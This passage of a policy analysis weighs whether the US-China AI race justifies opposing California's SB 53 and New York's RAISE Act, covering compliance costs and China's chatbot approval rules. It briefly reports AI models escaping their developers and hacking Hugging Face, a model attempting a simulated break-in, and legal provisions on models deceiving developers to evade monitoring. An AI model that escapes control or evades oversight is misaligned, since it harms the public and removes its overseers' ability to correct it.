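Other evidence counts against this charge. China's 2017 plan sets the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and reports that China has told leading AI figures not to travel to the United States. He and Heeks write that Chinese military writers call AI-enabled warfare "a focal point in major power competition". But their review also cites a study of Chinese-language articles in which most defense experts saw serious obstacles to using AI in their own forces and expected America to keep its military lead.

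China could be dangerous even if its goals for AI differ from Silicon Valley's. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who is generally skeptical of the AI race narrative, worries about AI surveillance. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter ChinAI, he also accepts that China's rules on reporting software flaws might give its government early access to a powerful hacking model. This is only a possibility, because the rules are vague about who has to report what.

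Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Beijing has not organized itself to reach superintelligence first. But the China argument assumes only that Chinese developers would keep working while American ones paused. Moonshot got within months of the frontier without a national AGI program, and it would presumably have kept working through an American pause. Beijing's intent matters more to the claim that a pause would hand China superintelligence, since a government that isn't seeking superintelligence might not use the extra time to pursue it.

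American safety rules have little effect on the dangers that do not depend on superintelligence. Chinese police, for example, would have the same surveillance tools whether or not California required OpenAI to publish a safety plan.

### Could talk of a race start one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's larger worry is that Americans who believe in the race will cause it. Arbel and Tokson describe how this could happen. The United States speeds up because it thinks China is racing. Chinese leaders see the extra investment as a sign of hostile intent and speed up too, which seems to prove the Americans right. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps that each side considers defensive look threatening to the other.

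There is a little evidence that American talk of a race is affecting China. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose first line says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The researchers He and Heeks also report the view that the Chinese government treats AI as a security matter partly because America does. But China published its plan to lead the world in AI before most of the American talk began, so the talk can't have started China's ambition. Rendall and colleagues add that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips.

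*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, is mostly about the effects of the arms race metaphor. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind it, accepts that countries will compete over AI but thinks this language encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as Britain. The historian Lawrence Freedman shows how domestic pressure can lock states into competitions as much as real strategic need can. Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, uses Japan's experience to warn that countries lose influence when they become complacent about new technology, a warning closer to the other side's view.

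These are reasons to speak carefully, but they don't show that anyone has exaggerated the threat. An accurate warning can still provoke the rival it describes. If Chinese models really are three months behind, an American official who says so may make a race more likely.

### How much a lead is worth

The consequences of a Chinese lead depend mainly on whether it would last. Amadori and colleagues, who want international limits on AI, call the view that it would last the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI can improve itself, even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to invent new weapons and defenses, and eventually it can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in such a situation "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Anyone who accepts all of these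 steps has good reason to fear even a short Chinese lead.

The size of the lead matters. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, and China would probably remain a great power if its AI stayed nearly as good. By the same reasoning, the United States would probably remain a great power if China were slightly ahead.

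The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that no one can win the AI race. The space race ended when someone reached the moon, but AI has no finish line. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or frightening it into submission. Otherwise the rival catches up, because knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. They acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs.

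They also doubt that self-improving AI would be an exception. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader down. The follower would get the same boost once its own AI could improve itself.

Arbel and Tokson's point that the race has no finish line proves less than they suggest. Prasad and Welch also called AI an indefinite race in 2023, but they concluded that the United States must always stay ahead, because a country is in danger for as long as it is behind. Even a temporary lead can do great harm. Arbel and Tokson call the strategic advantages of superintelligence "potentially enormous", and their main objection to racing for it is that nobody knows how to control it. That objection is about the dangers of AI, and it would hold however large the threat from China was.

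The argument about leaks is more useful against the China argument, because it is another reason to think that d, the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress, is high. If d is high, the United States would gain less of a lead by speeding up and lose less of its lead by slowing down.

ChinAI disputes a different assumption, that the next two years will decide everything. In January 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic's May 2026 paper is about 2028. Ding jokes that AGI is always two years away. He also doubts that new abilities would quickly change the balance of power. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new military capability into use within weeks, but Ding studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity, for example, took decades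 to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons.

Ding sees the same friction in AI. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, for a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work. He thinks China would struggle more than America to put AI to use. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's armed forces are worse than America's at drawing on civilian technology. Kahl and Mitre believe the opposite about the armed forces.

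A reader replied that Ding barely considers that AI might improve itself and advance very quickly. The objection is serious because Anthropic's public models gained as much on Epoch's index between June and November 2026 as the frontier had typically gained in a year. A capable enough AI could also do some of the installation and learning that earlier technologies required of people. But Ding's conclusion matters even if AI keeps advancing. If armies and industries take ten years to absorb a new model, a six-month lead at the frontier will rarely decide which country is stronger.

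Even if adoption is slow, America could still lose in other ways. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns that poorly explained export controls and trade disputes are driving other countries away from American technology, and that China, which has built telephone networks and data centers around the world, is well placed to supply a replacement. One commenter on the forum post *China won't win the AI race* thought China had a reasonable chance of leading in industrial automation, though that victory would be less decisive and less permanent than reaching superintelligence first. These threats may be real, but they come from trade policy and industrial automation, and rejecting a safety rule for frontier models would do little to reduce them.

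## Whether California's and New York's frontier laws slow American developers

Anyone who uses the China argument against a state safety law has to show that the law would noticeably slow American developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### What the two laws require

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as a stricter version. SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a developer can't escape the law by training a model in stages. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 sets no minimum training cost.

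Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, but most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), only a few companies currently meet both thresholds.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, before the law took effect, she signed amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of SB 53's definitions word for word.

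| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | The same, but "in detail" |
| Report on each new model | Due by the day of release | The same |
| Summary of risks from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
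| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Registration | None | A statement every two years, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but it lets the company choose the answers. The company can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The danger in question is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

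The report on a new model covers basic facts, such as its release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its tests for catastrophic risks and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Developers already publish a technical document called a system card with most new models, and a system card that contains this information satisfies the law.

The laws are written so that reportable incidents are rare. A developer must report deaths or injuries that occur after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it, and any harm from one of the catastrophes. It must also report when a model deceives it to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such deception.

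California's whistleblower rules protect employees who work on these risks and require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. Alexander writes in his summary that both laws protect whistleblowers, but New York's amended text contains no such protection.

Neither law requires a developer to wait or get approval before releasing a model. The closest requirement is a New York rule that bars large developers from building, releasing or running a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a company could file it long before a model was ready. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

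Illinois became the third state with a frontier law on July 6, 2026. The law goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its first duties start in January 2027 and the audits in 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a developer can hardly avoid all three.

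### What the duties add

California's legislators conceded in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. Developers also face similar duties in Europe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a company can show it complies with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The main difference is that California has companies publish the information on new models, while the AI Act has them send it to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

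| Duty | What large developers already did | What the state laws add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The major ones published one, and signers of the EU code owe one to the AI Office | Fines for not following it |
| Report on each new model | System cards | A summary of catastrophic-risk tests every time |
| Risks from internal use | Varied by company | A regular confidential summary for the state |
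| Incident reports | Companies chose what to disclose | A legal deadline |
| Whistleblower protection (California) | Depended on the company and general employment law | A ban on retaliation and an anonymous channel |
| Audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Some testing by outsiders | A yearly audit, published with redactions |

Most of this is paperwork about work the companies were doing anyway. Brookings points out that the paperwork recurs, because the framework needs a yearly review and the state expects regular summaries. The bigger change is that the state can now fine a company for breaking its own promises. A developer that could once skip a test when a rival was about to release a model would now have to run the test or publicly rewrite its framework. The law is meant to prevent such shortcuts, and doing so could slow a developer somewhat in a close race.

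Some advocates of stricter rules think SB 53 requires too little to slow anyone down. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and quotes Newsom's statement that the law "does a little, not enough".

### What compliance might cost

Opponents most often quote a figure of 17%. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026), which argues that state AI laws are crushing start-ups and helping China, attributes it to industry estimates and describes it as the overhead that compliance adds to the cost of AI systems. The figure probably comes from a 2021 study of the EU's AI Act, done when the act was still a draft and four years before SB 53. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the same percentage to that study and describes it as the maximum share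 of a system's total cost that compliance might account for.

The Fortune piece also says that California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, but those rules have little to do with frontier models. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, concludes that AI legislation could cost billions of dollars across the economy. It too starts from amendments to California's privacy law, along with federal reporting rules under President Biden's AI order. The estimate may well be right, but it covers thousands of businesses and can't be used to determine what OpenAI pays.

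Supporters have not measured the cost either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that it would be a small fraction of a frontier developer's spending, because a company that can afford the computing power for frontier AI can also afford the scrutiny, but it gives no figure. Alexander's estimate of 1% of training costs is explicitly a guess. Anthropic found its own safety plan a reasonable burden in 2024, which is better evidence, but the company favored such plans.

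No one has counted the staff that SB 53 requires, so the best available check is to assume a high number. If a company employed 100 people solely to comply with these laws, at $500,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year. The four American giants plan to spend an average of over $160 billion each in 2026, so this would be about 0.03% of one giant's spending. A company that had just reached $500 million in revenue would need a smaller team. Ten people would cost it $5 million, or 1% of its revenue, which matches Alexander's guess.

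One way to convert the cost of compliance into a delay is to assume that a company that diverts 1% of its budget makes 1% less progress. This probably overstates the delay, because managers cut the least useful work first.

| Share of the budget spent on compliance | Progress lost each year |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (100 staff at one of the giants) | About 3 hours |
| 1% (Alexander's guess, or ten staff at the smallest large developer) | About 4 days |
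| 17% (the figure from Europe) | 62 days |

How much this matters depends on the size of the lead and on d, the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. The delay that would shorten the lead by a tenth is 0.1 × lead ÷ (1 − d). With the lags measured in 2026, that gives:

| American lead | Delay needed if d = 0 | Delay needed if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 days | 49 days |
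| 6 months | 18 days | 37 days |
| 2 months | 6 days | 12 days |

If d is zero, a developer that loses four days a year would lose a tenth of a six-month lead in about five years, or a tenth of a two-month lead in about 20 months. At 17%, it would lose a tenth of the six-month lead in under four months and all of it in about three years. If that figure applied to frontier developers, the China argument against these laws would be strong.

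Delays in releasing models work differently because they don't add up from one model to the next. If preparing the report made every American model a week late, the lead in released models would be a week shorter and stay that way. A week is about 4% of a six-month lead and 11% of a two-month lead, and research could continue during that week.

### What has happened since January 2026

In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called this "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", Fortune (2026) reported. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, SB 53 had not delayed the model, which was already out when the group complained.

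A much more serious incident occurred in July, when two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar breakouts. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the OpenAI incident did not trigger California's disclosure rules, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, called this gap in the law a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

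In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed, to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. In September it also supported two new California laws on AI auditors and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety rules, according to *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

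OpenAI's request is some of the best evidence on how much SB 53 burdens developers. The company had told the White House that state laws endangered the American lead, yet after almost eight months under SB 53 it asked for the law to be expanded. OpenAI had other reasons to ask, since it had just been embarrassed and the new duty would also bind its competitors. Still, the request would be strange if SB 53 were causing OpenAI to lose ground to China.

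Anthropic's models also improved rapidly between June and November, which would be unlikely if SB 53 slowed development much, though they might have improved even faster without the law. The evidence for a slowdown is scaling01's suspicion that legal uncertainty led American developers to hold back models in July, but it doesn't single out SB 53.

California Governor Gavin Newsom claims more than the evidence supports. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued in September 2026, he wrote that SB 53 and the state's other technology laws prove that growth is "fully compatible with appropriate guardrails". He noted that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were in California. He had given the same number when he vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, which could mean that no companies had left or that the count had not been updated.

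The law's first year may also be a poor guide to later ones. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), was still advising California on which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. The state keeps the incident reports and the summaries of internal risks confidential, and its first public figures on incidents are due in January 2027.

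None of this evidence isolates SB 53's effect on the pace of development. A study could try to do so by collecting four dates for every frontier model since 2024: when training ended, when safety testing ended, when the system card was ready, and when the model was released. If developers now often wait for the system card after everything else is finished, the law may be delaying releases by that much. Researchers could then compare large developers with those under $500 million in revenue, which have to produce only a short report. They would have to account for newer models being more dangerous and needing longer testing under any law. Illinois's audits would allow a second test because they begin two years after SB 53 took effect, so a delay that appears only in 2028 would point to the audits.

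### The case that the laws do slow developers

Opponents can accept that SB 53 costs little to comply with and still object that it is one law among many. The Fortune piece gives the example of a hiring tool. California calls for bias tests and four years of records, New York City calls for an independent audit, and Colorado called for an impact assessment under a law it has since replaced. Because each place defines its terms differently, a company has to analyze the same product several times.

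California's legislators passed dozens more AI and privacy bills on the last day of their 2026 session, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom signed one that stops employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline people, despite a business group's complaint about "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". Another requires child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets injured children sue.

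These laws mostly apply to businesses that use AI or sell it for a particular purpose, so they are more likely to slow adoption than the training of the next model.

Lawyers disagree about whether the frontier laws form a patchwork. Levi and colleagues say they add to one, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice. The texts support the second view, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three states. But consistent rules can still be burdensome. The GW Regulatory Studies Center finds that the three laws together move American regulation toward something comparable to the EU's AI Act, as opponents fear.

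Legal uncertainty is another burden on developers. A company must follow its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Cautious lawyers may respond by slowing decisions down, or by writing a framework too vague to break. New York's regulators can add reporting duties without a new law, and the Trump administration might still challenge any of the three statutes in court. The low maximum fines limit how much a developer could lose by guessing wrong.

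In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz shortly before Newsom signed SB 53, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) go further, arguing that proposals like California's and New York's risk violating the Constitution because they impose costs far outside the state that outweigh the benefits inside it. Their firm invests in companies that would bear the costs. The same was true of Ramaswamy's letter on SB 1047.

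The Fortune piece also cites Harvard researchers who describe a "compliance trap" for smaller firms. SB 53 largely avoids this. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to publish a short report on each model, report critical incidents, tell the truth about catastrophic risks and protect whistleblowers. The section on fines mentions only large developers. However, KPMG expects the number of companies above the thresholds to rise by 2030, perhaps quickly. SB 53 also states that further legislation may be needed for smaller companies.

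Publishing safety information might also help Chinese developers directly. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or weaknesses. Both laws let companies redact trade secrets and anything that would harm national security, as long as they describe generally what they removed. A document about when a company would stop a release is also of limited use to a rival trying to train a better model.

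The most worrying possibility for opponents is that stricter rules will follow. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, and Illinois added audits. On November 18, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training and release. In an emergency, it could order a company to shut down a model. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

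A cap of that kind would deliberately slow developers at the point where people who believe in a self-improving loop think a few months could decide everything. For them, the China argument fully applies to the cap, whatever the effect of SB 53. The proposals aren't law, and Californians could adopt reporting rules without adopting a cap. But opponents can fairly reply that the agencies, definitions and auditors created for a light law make a stricter one easier to pass.

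Some free-market advocates support mandatory transparency as a first step. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### What research on other regulation shows

Economists have studied for decades whether regulation holds companies back, mostly by looking at pollution rules. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that strict but well-designed environmental rules can push companies into improvements that at least cover the cost of complying. In one of their examples, Dutch flower growers under pressure to stop polluting soil and water moved their plants into greenhouses that recirculate water. This cut their use of fertilizer and pesticide and improved the flowers. Critics replied that companies usually find ways to save money without a law requiring it.

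In a 2017 review of the evidence, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy, but that the effects are small compared with other influences on where companies produce and sell. The rules did encourage cleaner technology, but the gains from it did not seem large enough to cover what the regulated companies had spent.

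This is mildly reassuring about SB 53, but only part of it applies. Environmental rules often force a factory to buy equipment or change how it makes things, while SB 53 mainly requires documents, so its direct costs should be lower. A factory can also escape a rule by moving abroad and exporting its goods back, whereas the frontier laws apply where people use the model.

Success is also measured differently. A steelmaker would barely notice losing 1% of its productivity, but losing 1% a year might matter to a country with a two-month lead. The kind of benefit Porter and van der Linde described is at least possible in AI. If safety rules led developers to contain their models better, the developers might avoid some of the accidents and forced pauses that Parrack describes at OpenAI.

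Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, is a closer comparison because it regulates software. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* cites studies that link the GDPR to fewer new apps and a larger market share for big companies. But the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while SB 53 applies to a handful of developers. If the frontier laws did favor the biggest companies, consumers might pay higher prices, but the American lead over China would be fairly safe because those companies hold it.

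### Whether the laws cover Chinese developers

On paper, both laws cover Chinese developers as well as American ones. SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model and has no nationality or location requirement. New York's law applies to models developed, released or run at least partly in the state. Under both laws, releasing a model includes letting others copy or modify it, which would seem to cover posting its weights online.

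Alibaba's revenue exceeds $500 million, so it would have the same duties as Google if it trained a model above the computing threshold. A Chinese start-up with less revenue would have only the short report and the other basic duties. Outsiders may struggle to tell how much computing power went into a Chinese model, and SB 53 requires state officials to consider how easily others can verify its definitions when they recommend changes.

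Lehane was right that states can enforce their laws more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones. California's attorney general could sue a Chinese company for up to $1 million per violation, but collecting the money would be difficult if the company had no office, customers or assets in the United States. Courts might also refuse to apply SB 53 to a model that a company trained in Beijing and merely posted online, because they presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders, as Ramaswamy pointed out about SB 1047. A company like Alibaba that sells cloud services to Americans has more to lose. If complying with the laws cost American developers 1% of their budgets, their disadvantage would come to about four days a year.

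## China's own AI rules

Chinese developers answer to a stricter regulator than any American state has created. Before a company opens a new chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to test the model, send the results to the government and wait for clearance, which no American law requires. Opponents of the China argument conclude that if Chinese companies could close most of a 14-month lag under these rules, regulation alone doesn't decide who leads.

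### The rules from 2022 to 2026

China has no single AI law. Its agencies have regulated one kind of product after another:

| Date | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in feeds, searches and online shops | Let users switch off personalization, and file influential algorithms with the regulator |
| January 2023 | Synthetic media, such as generated voices and faces | File influential services, label the content and verify users' identities |
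| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Keep out banned content, use lawful training data, and assess and file influential services |
| September 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Higher fines for security failures, and a first article on AI |
| March 2026 | Ethics reviews | Set up an ethics committee, and submit some high-risk work to outside experts |
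| July 2026 | Humanlike chatbots | Assess safety before launch and protect children and the elderly |

The 2022 and 2023 rules on recommendations and synthetic media cover ordinary internet products. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules for the law firm Han Kun, explains that a shopping site may not use data on customers' habits to charge some of them unfairly high prices. Video apps must offer a mode for minors that limits what they watch and for how long.

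The August 2023 measures on generative AI matter most to frontier developers. Seven agencies issued them, according to AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A provider must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep its model from inciting subversion or harming the nation's image. It must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and protect personal information. Inspectors can make the company explain where its training data came from, how workers labeled it and how the algorithms work, a power that has no counterpart in California's SB 53.

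The new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law adds little to this, because it gives developers no specific duties. It commits the state to supporting algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improving ethics rules and risk monitoring.

The rules added in 2026 respond to newer products. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that the earlier rules gave only limited guidance on ethics, on AI agents that act for their users, and on chatbots that behave like people. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companion apps may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to anyone under 18. They must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine, and if a user seems suicidal, the company must contact a guardian or emergency contact. A provider must repeat its safety assessment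 when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

These rules exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools, so they hardly affect competition over the best models. But they undercut the China argument against American legislators' proposals to protect children from companion chatbots, because Beijing has already imposed such rules on its own companies.

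### Getting a chatbot approved

China requires AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to pass a security assessment and complete a filing. Almost any chatbot open to the general public qualifies, because it can discuss politics with millions of people. Although officials call it a filing, it works much like a license, since the company can't properly launch until the regulator accepts it.

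The company first checks its training data and its model's answers. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set the pass marks in February 2024, and a national standard built on them took effect in November 2025. The committee lists 31 risks for developers to test. These are the minimum samples:

| What the company checks | Sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
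| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | 15 |

The last test stops developers from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything related to China. Developers must also screen each source before collecting data from it, and exclude it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

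The company then submits its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which passes the application to Beijing. Officials can test the model themselves and send it back for more work. A business that only builds an app on someone else's approved model only needs to register with the local office. The app must show users the name of the model and its filing number.

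A company that breaks the rules after launch can expect a warning, public criticism or an order to fix the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking it.

### How many services have passed, and how long it takes

Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator's notice of November 20, counts 1,245 services that had completed the national filing by October 31, along with 955 apps that had registered locally. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The pace has been rising:

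| Period | New national filings | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 302 | |
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 |
| September and October 2026 alone | 133 | 67 |

The regulator clears two services a day, so it isn't stifling the industry. But the totals don't include failed applications, companies that never applied, or how long successful applicants waited. The 2023 measures set no deadline for a decision.

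Evidence of delay comes mostly from single cases. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until August 31, two weeks after the measures took effect. In the meantime, invited users could try the chatbot and Baidu kept improving it. The wait may also reflect the chatbot's weaknesses and the fact that the rules were still being written.

Apple's case looks worse, but it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek or Alibaba face, because Apple is a foreign company that had to find a Chinese partner during a trade dispute. Its AI features reached American customers in October 2024, and it did not complete the Chinese filing for tablets and laptops until about November 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

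Established Chinese developers may wait little before releasing each new model. In September and October 2026, only one service changed the details of an existing filing, although Chinese companies update their models constantly. Some of those updates may have counted as new services, but many probably went out under an old filing, which would make approval mainly a hurdle for newcomers.

### The rebuttal from China's example

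The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu as racing to match OpenAI and Anthropic while complying with more regulations than their foreign competitors. The Chinese companies have still come close. Anyone who argues that safety rules will make America lose the race therefore has to explain why heavier rules did not stop China from competing.

Chinese executives complain mainly about chips. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that in January 2026, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed American export controls. At a Shanghai conference in July, engineers described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese developers still trained their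 frontier models largely on advanced foreign hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad.

These complaints are weaker evidence than they seem. One analyst told Semafor that the executives were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips. A Chinese chief executive who needs the regulator's approval is also unlikely to blame the regulator at a conference. Still, the difference in computing power is about seven to one, and a filing requirement is unlikely to matter more than that.

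China's example rules out the broad claim that a country with serious AI regulation must fall far behind. It doesn't show that the rules didn't slow Chinese AI development, since developers might have caught up sooner without them. Chinese developers also had American models to study, so their success under regulation does not prove that a leader, with no one to copy, would do as well.

Citing China's approval rules against the China argument can also strengthen that argument's first premise. If a Chinese model released two months after a comparable American one had spent a month waiting for approval, its developer would be only one month behind.

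### Where the comparison fails

China's rules cover different risks from California's and New York's. TC260's 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of others' rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. None of the groups covers the risk that a model could help someone design a pathogen or that it might escape its developer's control. A model like Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated break-in, could still pass every test in the table.

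Political filters can also burden developers less than catastrophic-risk tests do. Developers can add keyword lists and refusal training late in development. Testing whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack requires specialists, and the result might be a reason not to release the model. China's experience with political filtering rules is therefore only weak evidence about rules that require catastrophic-risk tests.

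The 2023 measures also do not apply to companies and universities that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A Chinese developer can therefore train the largest model it can afford, use it internally and sell access abroad without completing the filing. Latham & Watkins thinks the humanlike chatbot rules probably do not cover internal use or research either. SB 53, by contrast, also covers models that large developers use only internally. The ethics rules of March 2026 may narrow this gap, because they apply to organizations whose AI activities pose ethical risks, even if those organizations sell nothing to the public. But the rules require expert review mostly for work that affects people's behavior, emotions or health.

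Because of this exemption, China's example does not help supporters of a pause. Beijing has never ordered its developers to stop training, so its record provides no evidence of what happens to a country that does.

Chinese regulators can also relax a rule when it becomes inconvenient. The 2023 measures provide for "tolerant and cautious" management of generative AI, and the final text dropped a draft requirement that providers have users register their real identities (Library of Congress, 2023). The rules on synthetic media still require identity checks, however, so that concession was smaller than it looked. An American agency can also choose not to enforce a law, but courts, state attorneys general and private lawsuits leave it with less control over the outcome.

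The written penalties are also light. For companion apps, the fines specific to the new rules run from about $1,500 to $30,000, far below SB 53's maximum. But the regulator can also suspend a service, and companies have little chance of overturning its decision in court. Chinese companies probably fear suspension more than fines, and for a company with millions of users it is a far stronger threat than anything in SB 53.

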